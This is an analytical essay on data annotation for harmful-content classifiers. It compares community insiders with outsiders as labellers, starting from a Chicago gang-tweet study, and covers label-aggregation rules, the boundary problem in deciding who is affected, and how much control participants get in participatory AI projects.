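Hand gestures explain much of the gap. They appeared in 572 tweets, and the pairs disagreed on 42% of those, which accounts for about 240 of the 350 disputes. In interviews, the community members explained that "throwing up" a gang's sign shows affiliation with it, while "throwing down" the sign shows disrespect. A hand gesture made neither student more likely to label a tweet as aggression. When the students disagreed with each other, the picture often contained a handgun, which anyone can recognise. Hiring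 more students would probably not have revealed that the gestures mattered.

Pictures of joints had the opposite effect. The pairs disagreed about substance use on a quarter of the 185 tweets that showed a joint, and in about 95% of those disagreements only the students applied the label. The community members evidently didn't think a joint in the picture was enough to show that a tweet was about substance use.

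Patton and colleagues suggest two reasons why community members and students labeled aggression differently. Community members may flag anything doubtful because missing a real threat could mean the death of someone they know, while the students would lose little by missing one. The students may also have been reluctant to apply a label that fits a stereotype of young Black people. If these explanations are right, a student and a community member could understand a gesture the same way and still label it differently.

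The experiment can't separate these explanations, partly because the two pairs were given different tasks. The students learned the project's categories and followed its procedure for checking context. The researchers gave the community members no definition of aggression because they wanted to learn how the members themselves defined it. The community members also worked fast, finishing the whole set within about 48 hours on average, and said in the interviews that they had sometimes picked the wrong label by accident. Some of the 330 extra flags could therefore come from a broader definition of aggression or from mistakes.

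The study does not establish which labels were true. The interviews covered about 60 tweets, and many of the explanations sound convincing. One of the two community members recognised a handmade card as the kind people send from prison, and both recognised a drawing of several faces as a group of local rappers who had been killed. But nobody asked the people who posted the tweets what they had meant, or checked whether a fight followed. Patton and colleagues also doubt that each tweet has one correct label, a doubt raised in the earlier study.

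Using insiders' labels may not protect young people from suspicion. In the earlier study, the two young men stopped the team from mistaking song lyrics for threats. Here, however, at least one community member saw aggression in 24% of the tweets, compared with 7% for the students. A classifier trained on the community members' labels would probably flag far more teenagers than one trained on the students' labels.

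### Earlier research on who annotates

In 2016 Zeerak Waseem compared labels from feminist and antiracist activists with labels from amateurs recruited without any special criteria. According to *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022), the amateurs were more likely to mislabel posts as racist or sexist. Calling these posts mislabelled assumes that the activists were right. Activists have also usually thought hard about racism and sexism, so the comparison is better evidence about the effect of that expertise than about the effect of belonging to a targeted group. Goyal and colleagues add that expert labels can be biased. They cite a classifier trained on such labels that flagged tweets as sexist nearly twice as often when the language was associated with Black users as when it was associated with white users.

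Their own experiment tested membership more directly. They had an African American pool, an LGBTQ pool and a control pool that was neither label the same 25,500 news comments. All the raters were American, and each pool gave every comment five ratings. The differences between pools were statistically significant on most measures but usually small. LGBTQ raters' odds of giving a comment a more toxic rating were only about 4% higher than the control pool's, and African American raters did not differ significantly from the control pool on toxicity. African American raters' odds of seeing a threat were about 40% higher than the control pool's, but they were less likely to see insults.

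Averages can hide disagreements that cancel out. On about 12% of comments, each specialised pool's average toxicity rating differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale. The specialised pools were harsher on some of these comments and more lenient on others. Of these disputed comments, 71% mentioned an identity group, compared with about half of the comments on which the pools agreed exactly. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) likewise notes that annotators' identities seem to matter most when the content concerns their own group.

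A difference between group averages is also weak evidence about any one person, and assuming otherwise is called the ecological fallacy. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) trained programs to predict how each of 5,002 annotators would label comments for toxicity. The basic version learned from each person's previous labels. A second version also used a demographic trait, such as gender or age, and a third used randomly assigned groups instead. For women, the three versions scored 62.2, 62.3 and 62.4 out of 100 on macro-F1. Using real demographic groups did not significantly improve predictions compared with using random groups for any trait.

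However, the basic version already had a sample of each person's judgements, and the comments covered toxicity in general. The experiment shows that knowing someone's gender or age adds little once a team knows how they label, but not that someone from a particular Chicago neighbourhood has nothing to add about posts from there.

### What newer experiments found

Recent studies have matched annotators to the content more closely. *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) is a dataset of 6,822 posts about eight groups, including Black, Jewish and Muslim people and women. Its 828 annotators gave each post six labels, half of them from members of the group the post was about. Insiders and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of posts, and outsiders more often saw toxicity where insiders saw none. On posts about Asian people, however, outsiders more often missed harm that insiders saw. A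 program wrote the posts and the conversations added around many of them, so the results may not carry over fully to real arguments.

In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025), three African American speakers of African American Vernacular English and nine people who don't speak it labelled the emotions in 875 tweets from Los Angeles. The speakers generally saw more emotion, including more anger, but the non-speakers saw more disgust in tweets with many features of the dialect. The non-speakers' labels also depended more on the dialect's use of profanity.

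Insiders therefore flag more posts than outsiders in some studies and fewer in others. This makes sense if they know things that outsiders don't, since they might clear a post because they recognise an insult as banter, or flag one because they recognise a gang sign. So a team can't imitate insiders simply by telling outsiders to be stricter or more lenient.

Other recent work suggests that broad demographic categories have little effect on their own. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) reanalysed several datasets of harmful language with a statistical model that accounted for how strict each annotator was and how bad each post was. In two of these datasets, one of offensive comments and one of hate speech, no annotator characteristic had a clear effect by itself. The wording of the post mattered more, and sometimes so did the combination of wording and annotator characteristics.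 In the data on offensive comments, for example, hateful words influenced older annotators' ratings more than younger ones'.

Earlier researchers had found demographic differences in the same offensive-comment data. Maurer and colleagues think these may have disappeared in their analysis because their model accounts for how strict each person is. Strictness is a serious problem for the Chicago comparison, which had only two people on each side, because two strict community members and two lenient students could have produced much of the gap even if membership made no difference. The hand gestures are better evidence because they involve something specific that the community members understood and the students didn't.

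Two further studies show that labels depend heavily on the content being labeled. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) found that labels for posts about American elections were only weakly linked to annotators' education and where they lived. In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), a study of sexism in tweets, differences between the tweets accounted for 92% of the variation in labels, but the odds of a Black annotator calling a tweet sexist were still 5.5 times those of a white annotator. Both findings can hold if people agree about most tweets but one group reads the borderline ones very differently.

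In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) asked whether recruiting people with relevant experience is enough, or whether the task also has to bring that experience to mind. They had 104 people rate short, ambiguous posts about immigration, religion or gender. Half had relevant lived experience, such as having migrated. Before rating, some people in each half read about a related public dispute, discussed it with a chatbot that asked about their own lives, and received a short first-person account based on what they had said.

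Recruiting people with lived experience made no significant difference to the harm ratings, but the conversation significantly raised the average from 2.78 to 3.12 on a five-point scale. The effect was larger among people who had not been recruited for relevant experience, who often drew on other parts of their lives. Munir and colleagues had chosen posts that people from different backgrounds were likely to read differently, and they acknowledge that participants may have guessed what the researchers wanted. Still, the result fits what happened in Chicago, where the two young men's knowledge became useful to the team only after training had drawn it out.

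### Closer to what the writer meant

None of these findings shows that insiders' labels are better, because "better" could mean at least three things: closer to what the writer meant, more consistent, or more useful for the system's purpose. The first meaning is the most natural when a label is supposed to record whether the writer was threatening, joking or grieving. Testing it requires knowing what the writer meant, and almost no researchers ask the writer.

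In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 123 people submit 729 of their own social media posts and label what each one expressed, choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral". Six strangers then labelled each post. Three shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and the other three differed on at least two of these.

The similar strangers came slightly closer to the writers' own labels, with an average F1 score of 0.30 against 0.28 for the other strangers. They identified 39% of the emotions the writers had chosen, compared with 35% for the others. The difference was statistically significant, but both groups missed most of the emotions, and language models came closer than either group. One writer introduced a pet dove and labelled the post with love, excitement and optimism, which few strangers would guess from the words alone.

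The experiment probably understates what a neighbour could add. Someone of the same age, race and gender may not know a writer's friends, local rivalries or private jokes. Understanding the Chicago tweet about "Jay Smokin" required knowing who had died and which gang the writer was close to. One of the two students in the 2019 comparison was African American, yet both flagged far fewer tweets than either community member.

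Writers' own answers aren't always reliable either. Li and colleagues suspected that some of their participants' labels were wrong, and a teenager who had threatened someone would have an obvious reason to call it a joke. The writer's intent may also be the wrong standard, since a boast meant for friends can still provoke a rival.

### More consistent

Consistency is much easier to measure because it requires only the labels. On aggression, the two Chicago community members' labels had a correlation of 0.54, compared with 0.23 for the two students. But the students were more consistent on loss, at 0.82 compared with 0.66. Dorn and colleagues found that insiders agreed more than outsiders on anger, with an average kappa of 0.71 compared with 0.50. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, however, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) found very low agreement among insiders who labelled reclaimed slurs.

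The choice of measure can change which group looks more consistent. The Chicago students disagreed about aggression on only 5.7% of tweets, compared with 13.4% for the community members. But both students applied the label to only about 20 tweets, while both community members applied it to nearly 190. Correlation accounts for this difference, so the community members score higher on it.

*Counting on Consensus* (2026) warns that a group of similar experts can agree closely while amplifying a shared bias. In the experiment by Munir and colleagues, by contrast, agreement fell after people had talked about their experiences, from 0.111 to 0.066 on a scale where 0 is chance. Munir and colleagues count this as a success because they want the labels to show how differently people read the same post, though a team looking for one correct answer would count it as a failure.

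Annotators can disagree about a post without either of them having misread it. In a dataset of 20,148 social media posts, annotators had highlighted the words that led them to choose "hate speech", "offensive" or "normal". Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, looked at posts where annotators had split between "hate speech" and "offensive". In 58% of the pairs who chose different labels, at least half of the words that either person highlighted were highlighted by both. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. They had apparently noticed the same evidence but disagreed about whether it amounted to hate speech.

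The Chicago team could have used this method to investigate its 350 disputes. If a community member marked a hand sign and a student marked nothing, the student probably lacked knowledge that training could supply. If both marked the sign but only one chose "aggression", they disagreed about how serious it was, and more information about gangs might not have changed either label.

### More useful for the purpose

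Labels can also be better in the sense that a system trained on them performs better. Suvarna and colleagues trained the same language model on different sets of labels. The model labeled 75.2% of test posts correctly when trained on insiders' labels, 72.3% when trained on outsiders' labels and 74.9% when trained on the majority label from both groups combined. Of the 669 test posts, the model trained on insiders' labels got about 19 more right than the one trained on outsiders' labels, but only about two more than the one trained on the combined labels.

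Insiders had also supplied the correct answers for the test. If outsiders had supplied them, a model trained on outsiders' labels might well have scored higher. Using insiders' answers is defensible here because the researchers had asked whether each post would be toxic to the group it was about, and members of that group are well placed to judge. It would be harder to defend for aggression in Chicago, where the question is partly what a rival gang will do next.

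Insiders' labels can also reveal mistakes that outsiders would overlook. Dorn and colleagues used their insiders' labels as the standard for tweets with many dialect features. By that standard, a popular emotion-detection program wrongly labelled 60% of the dialect tweets without anger as angry, compared with 25% of other tweets without anger. The program's labels for anger, disgust and joy matched the outsiders' labels more closely than the insiders', so a team that tested it only against outsiders' labels would probably have thought it worked better. However, the insider standard was weak because only one or two people labelled each dialect tweet.

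The same labels could be good for one system and bad for another, depending on what happens to the flagged posts. In about 330 tweets, only the Chicago community side saw aggression. If all of them went to an outreach worker, and missing a real threat were 20 times as bad as checking a harmless tweet, at least 16 would have to be real threats for flagging them all to be worthwhile. If they went to the police instead, a false alarm could do a teenager serious harm. If that harm were as bad as missing a threat, at least 165 would have to be real.

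A project may be able to afford only a few hours of an insider's time. Patton and colleagues trained a simple program to predict which tweets the two pairs would disagree about. Using a list of what each picture contained, the program reached an F1 score of about 0.55 after 50 tweets, compared with about 0.25 for guessing. A team could use such a program to send community members the tweets that students are most likely to label wrongly, or at least differently.

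### A test that could tell these meanings apart

A better experiment would use new posts, because nobody can now act on tweets from 2017. It would need dozens of community members and dozens of outsiders, so that one unusually strict person couldn't decide the result. Half of each group would learn the project's definition of aggression, and the other half would use their own. If the community members who learned the definition flagged as few posts as the students did, the gap in Chicago probably came from the instructions. If they still flagged many more, the researchers could look at which parts of each post the annotators relied on.

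The researchers would then need a separate measure for each meaning of "better":

- **What the writer meant:** writers who had agreed to take part would label their own posts in private, with a guarantee that nobody could use their answers against them. Researchers would also check facts such as the source of a lyric.
- **Consistency:** each annotator would label some of the same posts again a month later, without seeing their first answers. This would separate people who change their minds from people who steadily disagree with one another.
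- **Usefulness:** outreach workers would see every post that anyone had flagged, without knowing who had flagged it, and record whether it led them to a real conflict. They would also record conflicts that no flag had warned them about, and any harm to people whom a flag had wrongly drawn attention to.

Different measures of label quality might favour different groups. Suppose a teenager posts a picture of himself throwing down a rival gang's sign to make his friends laugh. An outsider labels it harmless. The community members all label it aggression, and do so again a month later. An outreach worker follows up on their labels and finds that the rivals have seen the picture and are angry. The outsider's label is closer to what the teenager meant, but the community members' labels are more consistent and more useful for preventing a fight.

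## Who speaks for a community whose members disagree

A team that wants affected people to choose the labels, or to run the whole project, has to decide who those people are. At least four groups had a stake in the Chicago classifier. Young people might come under suspicion because of their posts. Their families feared shootings, and someone could die if the program missed a warning. Outreach workers would have to follow up on the alerts. Rivals could be both protected and put under suspicion, since the program might flag a tweet that threatened a young man and then flag his reply.

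### Deciding who is affected

Political theorists use the term "boundary problem" for the question of who belongs to the group that gets to decide. A group can't settle this by voting, because somebody would first have to decide who may vote, which raises the same question again. One popular answer is the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, note that many people credit its modern form to the political scientist Robert Dahl, who thought it very likely the best general principle of inclusion. Dahl also saw that it could have strange implications, and repeated a friend's half-serious suggestion that Latin Americans should vote in United States elections.

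The all-affected principle seems to avoid the endless series of votes because it starts from a fact about whom a decision affects. In 2007 the political philosopher Robert Goodin argued that this fact often isn't known in time. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* (Lagerspetz 2015) explains that whom a decision affects depends on what is decided.

A team can't invite only the people its decision will affect unless it already knows what it will decide. Suppose the Chicago team is choosing who will receive the alerts. If it chooses outreach workers, the decision affects their workload and the teenagers they visit. If it chooses the police, the decision affects teenagers whom officers might stop, including some who have never posted anything. If it builds nothing, the decision affects people whom a warning might have saved.

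Goodin proposed including everyone whom any of the options could affect, which here means all four groups and probably more. But almost any decision uses time or money that could have gone to somebody else. Goodin therefore accepted that, in principle, the rule gives "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world". *Constituting the polity, constituting the demos* (2012) argues instead for counting only the people a decision actually affects.

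Lagerspetz objects that Goodin's rule lets in too many people. If a decision affects a thousand people and a million others can vote on it, the thousand no longer control their own lives. Goodin had replied that people with nothing at stake would vote at random and cancel one another out. Lagerspetz finds this unrealistic, because people also vote out of prejudice or a mistaken idea of their interests. In a citywide vote on the Chicago classifier, people who live miles from any shooting might vote out of a general fear of gangs, and they would outnumber the teenagers and families with the most at stake.

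People can have influence without having an equal vote. Fung and Gray describe versions of the principle in which a person's influence grows with their stake. They also mention weaker forms of influence, such as speaking at a meeting or a law that makes officials review how their decisions affect people. A data team could use these ideas, but it would still have to compare stakes that have no common unit, such as those in a wrongful police stop and a missed shooting.

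*Who Should Decide?* (2024) argues that no general principle will settle such questions, and that people sometimes have no right to decide a matter even when they have a stake in it. A woman's choice of husband may deeply hurt a suitor she rejects, but he has no say in it and can at most ask her to be considerate. Similarly, a data team could take a rival's safety seriously without letting him label his enemies' tweets.

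Teams often recruit from a neighbourhood as a convenient stand-in for the people a system affects. In *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, Goodin argues that living close together matters only because neighbours usually deal with one another often, deeply and on many subjects. On social media, living nearby is a weaker guide to who deals with whom, since a relative who has moved to another state may join every argument while a next-door neighbour may not have an account.

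### Who gets asked

Whoever recruits participants usually decides who represents the community. Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025), in *RelAItionship Building*, examined 37 AI projects that involved participants and interviewed five researchers who had done such work. Researchers did most of the recruiting, usually through organisations. They tended to recruit people who would use the system or supply its data. Some projects left out people with a less direct connection, such as patients in a project on a tool for health workers. Several teams didn't record enough detail to show how they had found their participants.

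All five interviewees relied heavily on their personal networks. One worried about "talking to the same people with the same interests" and often contacted strangers instead, but strangers may not reply. Another described a colleague who emailed dozens of local non-profits without starting a collaboration. A third left out one group because getting permission to include it could have added years to the study, and regretted doing so. Kim and colleagues had a similar problem, since they contacted ten researchers they already knew of and interviewed no community groups.

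Working through an organisation solves some of these problems. Its staff know people whom a university doesn't, and can support them if the work is upsetting. But the organisation also decides which part of the community the researchers meet. The Chicago organisation chose two recent graduates of an anti-gang programme, which left out anyone who had refused to join the programme, had dropped out of it or was still in a gang. It also left out women, although the project had started with a girl's tweets. For the later comparison with students, the organisation picked two people, one of whom was its own outreach worker.

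Graduates of such a programme may still be the right people to hire. Someone still in a gang could be in danger for explaining its posts, or could use the job to get a rival into trouble. However, the programme may have changed how its graduates read posts. If it taught them that online insults lead to shootings, they may label insults as aggression more readily than friends who never enrolled. Hiring ten more graduates could then raise annotator agreement without adding anyone who reads the posts differently. Táíwò warns about this kind of selection in criticising deference to whoever is in the room.

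A team could reduce the problem by recruiting through several unconnected organisations, such as a school, a church and a legal-aid office. Kim and colleagues also recommend recording who refused or didn't answer, since this can reveal which communities are missing and why.

### Twenty-one people and three slurs

Better recruitment won't produce a single community view if none exists. Chance and colleagues looked for one in how people judge reclaimed slurs, which some members of the targeted group use among themselves with affection or pride. They studied the n-word, the b-word and an anti-gay slur they call the f-word, selecting 100 texts for each from about 12,000 posts and some existing datasets.

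Twenty-one annotators from Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities each chose one word to work on, so six to nine people judged each text. They decided whether the use was derogatory, whom it was aimed at, what the context was, and whether the writer was reclaiming the word. They also decided whether a moderation program should report the text as hate speech, first if the writer belonged to the group and then if the writer did not.

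To measure agreement, Chance and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, which works for any number of annotators and allows for missing labels:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Expected disagreement is how often two labels paired at random would differ. If half of all the answers to a question are "yes" and half are "no", random pairs would differ about 50% of the time. If the answers of two people judging the same text differ 47% of the time, alpha is 1 − 0.47/0.50, or 0.06. Like kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

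Averaged over the questions, alpha was 0.06 for the n-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.21 for the b-word. Researchers usually consider 0.80 high. No single question came close to that:

| Question | F-word | B-word | N-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the use derogatory? | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Whom is it aimed at? | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| What kind of reclamation is it, if any? | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
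| Report it, if the writer belongs to the group? | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Report it, if the writer does not? | 0.24 | 0.25 | −0.06 |

When nearly everyone gives the same answer, expected disagreement is tiny, so a few scattered dissenters can push alpha below zero. The negative figure therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people were evenly divided.

Some of the disagreement came from missing context. One text mentioned wanting "a lemonade moment", which one annotator took as a reference to Beyoncé and another thought was nonsense. Some of the f-word texts were about cigarettes, and at least one b-word text was about a dog.

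Other differences came from annotators' lives. In an interview, one trans annotator said they didn't reclaim the f-word because they thought it belonged more to gay men who aren't trans. A project could count this person as an LGBTQIA+ insider even though they considered themselves an outsider to that word. Another annotator didn't feel comfortable judging b-word texts that also contained slurs against groups they didn't belong to.

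Chance and colleagues recruited a small, unusual sample through Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML, which are professional networks for people in AI and machine learning. Fifty-four people answered the first survey and 21 finished the task. The researchers don't claim that the results apply to whole communities. People with similar jobs and education might agree more than the wider community would, although some of these annotators spoke English as a second language, which could have made them agree less.

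The annotators also had no training, because the researchers assumed that people in AI already understood why careful labels matter. With practice and discussion, they would probably have agreed more about what counts as reclamation. The trained annotators in Chicago agreed almost perfectly about aggression. But training can raise agreement by giving everyone the same rule, even if their own judgments would differ.

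The insiders still tended to want fewer texts containing the n-word or the f-word reported when they imagined a writer from their group. Chance and colleagues compared their answers with scores from Perspective API, a program that rates comments for toxicity without information about who wrote them. For n-word texts, the average gap between the program's score and the share of annotators who wanted the text reported was 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1 when annotators imagined a Black writer, and 0.14 when they imagined a writer who wasn't Black. So insiders can disagree about individual texts and still provide good evidence that a program treats their community's speech as if outsiders had written it.

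### One post and ten annotators

A team usually has to act on a post even when its annotators disagree. Take the invented post "Pull up tonight, we got something for you" and suppose that ten people label it, two of them insiders from the neighbourhood. Six of the eight outsiders choose "threat". The other two outsiders and both insiders choose "not a threat". The team could handle these labels in several ways:

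- **Majority vote:** every annotator counts once.
- **Extra weight for insiders:** each insider's label counts three times. For hate speech, a team might give this weight to members of the group under attack.
- **The full distribution:** the dataset records what share of annotators chose each label, and the classifier learns to predict those shares.
- **A model of each annotator:** a program learns to predict how each of the ten people would label any post, and the team combines the predictions afterwards.
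- **A jury:** the team decides how many seats each group gets, and a program fills them with simulated annotators.

The table compares the results with those for a second case, in which one insider switches to "threat". It assumes that the programs predict everyone correctly and that the jury has six seats for insiders and six for outsiders.

| Rule | Both insiders choose "not a threat" | The insiders disagree |
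|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 6 to 4: threat | 7 to 3: threat |
| Insiders count three times | 6 to 8: not a threat | 9 to 5: threat |
| Full distribution | 60% threat | 70% threat |
| Model each annotator, then take a vote | 6 to 4: threat | 7 to 3: threat |
| Jury, averaged over many draws | 4.5 to 7.5: not a threat | 7.5 to 4.5: threat |

When the insiders agree, the label depends on how much influence the team gives them. Counting their labels twice or giving them four of the twelve jury seats produces a tie, and any more influence changes the label to "not a threat". Keeping the full distribution avoids choosing a label, but someone still has to decide when to act. This post would trigger an alert at a 50% threshold but not at 80%.

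When the two insiders disagree, their labels cancel out however much extra weight they both get, and the outsiders' six-to-two majority decides the label. Weighting a community's labels therefore gives it little influence over the posts that divide its own members. To give it more influence, the team would have to prefer one insider to the other, perhaps because one of them knows the writer's friends.

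### Programs that predict each annotator

In *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021), Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran built a program that models each annotator. Most of its network is shared, so it can learn about language from everyone's labels, but each annotator has a separate final layer that learns only from that person's labels. The researchers mention the Chicago community members as an example of people who are rare on crowdwork sites and would lose a majority vote.

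They tested the program on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 annotators had labelled for hate speech. The program predicted every annotator's label and then took a majority vote. Its votes matched the real majority labels slightly better than an ordinary classifier did, with an F1 score of 59.5 against 57.3. On a second dataset, of Reddit posts labelled for emotion, neither method was clearly better.

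The predictions can also help find posts that are likely to divide people. The researchers scored each post by multiplying the number of predicted "yes" labels by the number of predicted "no" labels, then dividing by the square of the total. For the invented post, the score is 6 × 4 / 10², or 0.24, close to the maximum of 0.25. On the Gab posts, the average score was 0.17 when the program got the majority label wrong and 0.05 when it got it right. A team could therefore send high-scoring posts to a person.

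This method needs many labels from each annotator. In the emotion data, 29 of the 82 annotators supplied fewer than 1,000 training labels. When the researchers left these annotators out, their program did better relative to the ordinary classifier. The two young men in Chicago started with 185 tweets, so a team that did the same might drop the insiders first.

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) also models every annotator, but it lets the person running the system choose whose predictions count. That person might ask for a jury of six men and six women, with equal numbers of white, Hispanic, Asian American and Pacific Islander, and Black jurors. The program picks matching annotators at random, predicts their labels, repeats this with new juries and combines the results. It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a decision.

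Eighteen moderators of online communities used the system to design juries for judging toxic comments. Compared with the juries the original dataset would have produced, theirs had 2.9 times the share of non-white people and 31.5 times the share of non-binary people. Their choices changed 14% of the classifications. This is good evidence that a jury's make-up matters, but it doesn't show that the new classifications were better. The moderators also chose the juries themselves, without the people whose comments were being judged.

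A simulated juror can't discuss a post with other jurors or find out that someone mentioned in the post has died. In the example above, the same two people would fill all six insider seats, so the extra seats would increase their power without adding anyone else's knowledge.

*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) proposes grouping annotators by how much they agree, regardless of who they are. This grouping might show that former gang members disagree with one another as much as they disagree with students. A team would still have to decide which group's labels to use.

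### What the HateXplain results can show

Muhumuza and colleagues doubt that a better program can repair the damage once a team has collected its labels. They used HateXplain, a dataset whose annotators highlighted the words that led them to choose each label. Three annotators labeled each post, and they disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. In the test set, they disagreed on 950 posts, and for 405 of those (42.6%) they disagreed only about whether the post was hateful or merely offensive.

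The researchers trained three classifiers and compared their answers with the majority labels:

| What the classifier learned from | Accuracy on unanimous posts | Accuracy on disputed posts |
|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 80.1% | 57.9% |
| The full distribution | 80.2% | 57.7% |
| Each annotator's labels separately | 82.6% | 54.5% |

The third classifier was the least accurate on disputed posts, but also less confident in its mistakes. On posts at the border between hateful and offensive, its average confidence in a wrong answer was about 50%, compared with 71% for the classifier trained on majority labels. Low confidence could prompt a person to check the post.

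Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that teams need to change how they collect labels. They suggest replacing the choice between "hate speech" and "offensive" with a graded scale, and hiring annotators from the communities that the posts target. Both ideas are sensible, but the experiment didn't test them.

The accuracy figures are also hard to interpret because, as in the Arabic study, siding with the outvoted annotator counted as a mistake. The third classifier averaged everyone's predictions, which brought back much of the majority's advantage. The dataset doesn't record who the annotators were, so the researchers couldn't test a jury, and the "minority" in the paper's title, *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, could be anyone, from any background, who lost a vote of two to one.

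In their review of annotation research, Munir and colleagues make the stronger claim that majority voting typically favours a Western, white and male view. That may well be true where most annotators fit that description, but the HateXplain results can't confirm it.

### Choosing the rule is a use of power

The team influences the result of a majority vote by deciding whom to hire, even though the vote can look neutral because everyone counts equally. Eight insiders and two outsiders would probably have labelled the invented post differently. A jury makes this choice easier to see because someone has to write down the number of seats. In Chicago, researchers made the rule for settling disagreements.

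A team could let the community choose the rule, but it would then need to know who in the community should choose, which is the boundary problem again. It could at least publish the rule and show which labels would change under a different one, so that people it left out could object.

The team could also match the rule to what happens after a post is flagged. If alerts go to an outreach worker, one insider's concern might be enough to justify a visit. If they go to the police, the team might require every insider to agree, because a mistake could lead to an arrest. If the two insiders disagree about the invented post, it triggers an alert under the first rule but not the second. Whoever chooses the rule has to decide whether the fear of a shooting or of a wrongful arrest should count for more.

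## How much control affected people get in practice

Researchers or developers usually make choices like these themselves, even in projects that they call participatory. To study how often they share these choices, Delgado and colleagues coded 80 research papers whose authors reported using participatory methods to design an AI system, and interviewed 12 of those authors.

### Eighty papers and 131 projects

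In all 80 projects, participants had some influence on the user interface, such as how a program explains its answers. Eight projects let them influence the model, for example by choosing which features it uses or how confident it must be before it flags something. Eight let them help shape the system's scope and purpose, but none of the 80 let them rule out AI.

Project leads chose the participants in 74 of the 80 projects, and only three projects involved a community from beginning to end. Of the 68 teams that gathered people's views through methods such as surveys, interviews or role-play, 57 did so only once. Someone who answers a single survey can't object later if the purpose changes. No team began by discussing with participants what role the participants should have.

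The finding that nobody could rule out AI is partly a result of how Delgado and colleagues chose the papers. If participants had talked a team out of using AI, the team would probably never have published a paper about designing an AI system. The choice of papers doesn't explain the other figures as easily, and a separate study supports them. According to *Participatory AI*, Corbett and colleagues applied Arnstein's ladder to recent research and found that most projects informed or consulted people without sharing control.

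Many interviewees had wanted to do more. Managers set performance targets, universities expected quick publications, and grants ran out before relationships could develop. One interviewee admitted, "when I say participatory, I mean two hours". The same person argued that full participation would mean people coming to the office to make every decision, which would leave them no life of their own. Delgado and colleagues call this a straw man, and it does ignore the many arrangements between a two-hour session and a say in every decision. For example, a community could approve a system's purpose and release and leave the rest to engineers.

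Some teams replaced affected people with stand-ins. Teachers played children, actors played patients, and companies asked employees whose backgrounds resembled those of the people they wanted to reach. Other teams trained a program on participants' choices and let it vote for them. In one project on allocating resources, many participants' priorities changed as they compared cases. A person might at first want resources nearby, then begin to worry about poverty elsewhere. A program trained on that person's first answers would keep voting based on priorities they no longer held.

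Mushkani's 2026 atlas of 131 participatory AI projects gives a much more encouraging picture.

| What participants had a say in | 80 research papers | 131 projects in the atlas |
|---|---|---|
| The purpose | 8 (10%) | 85 (65%) |
| The model | 8 (10%) | 9 (7%) in development, 16 (12%) in training |
| The project as a whole | 3 (4%) involved a community throughout | 39 (30%) were community-led |

Another 26 projects in the atlas used co-design, in which participants and professionals design together, and 22 gave people a part in governing a system. Only six were public consultations.

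Much of the difference comes from the rules for including projects. Mushkani required public documents showing a channel through which affected people, their representatives or frontline workers could influence decisions. A team that only tested an interface on users would not have qualified, but Delgado and colleagues would have counted it if its paper described the work as co-design. Mushkani also concentrated on public, civic and humanitarian projects and deliberately added cases about governance, such as city registers of algorithms. The high figures therefore describe projects selected for giving people some influence, and they don't measure how often anyone used that influence to change a decision.

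Mushkani warns that the atlas is not a census. The searches were mainly in English and German, half the projects are in North America or Europe, and 25 of the 131 records have the lowest evidence grade. Neither collection can show how much control affected people have over AI in general, because most AI systems would not appear in either.

Both collections do show that participants rarely influence the model. This matters even if few people want to choose the settings of a neural network, because Delgado and colleagues count the threshold for flagging something as part of the model. In a system like the Chicago classifier, that threshold would determine how many harmless teenagers the program flags for each real threat it finds, so a team that leaves it to engineers would be letting them decide whom to burden.

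### The feminicide-news workshops

Participants had much more influence over the categories in a project on news about feminicide, the killing of women because of their gender. Gao, Cruxên and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining Data Work*, explain that news reports often blame the victim or treat each killing as an isolated event. Most of the research team had already worked with activists for five years and built two AI tools to help them find and record cases. The researchers then asked whether technology could also help journalists report more responsibly, perhaps through a program that recognised victim-blaming.

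The research team set this starting question and drafted a first list of good and bad reporting practices, based on existing guidelines for journalists. Between December 2024 and October 2025, 79 people from 35 countries used the list to label articles and helped revise it. They were mostly activists, journalists and researchers, and the team reached them through its own network and journalists' organisations.

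Fifty of them came to the first workshop, held online in English, Spanish and Portuguese. In small groups, they each labelled one to three articles, then discussed the articles and the categories. As a result, the team added pictures to the task and a category for grammar that excuses the killer by leaving him out of the sentence.

The workshop also showed that a single worldwide list would not work. The English draft gave "passionate outburst" as an example of sensational language. In Spanish this became "crimen pasional", a phrase people have long used to excuse such killings. Participants disagreed about whether a report should give the exact location of a crime, because practice differs between countries. The team therefore held separate workshops, with 31 people in Spanish and 14 in English.

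In the Spanish workshop, a group from Mexico discussed an article that repeatedly mentioned the victim's work as an escort. It described her killer first as a client and then as a "banker", so his status rose while hers fell. The group concluded that the list needed to cover how reports describe perpetrators as well as victims.

A Caribbean group read a Cuban report of a 17-year-old killed with "several machete blows" in a poor settlement. One participant had labelled the phrase sensationalism. Another pointed out that readers associate machetes with poor communities, so the detail also makes their residents look violent. The first participant was persuaded and proposed widening the "othering" category, which covers reports that present people as alien or inferior.

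The participants heard the reason for the othering label and changed the definition. Annotation teams normally handle disagreement by voting, which would have counted one label for sensationalism and one for othering, and lost the reason for the second.

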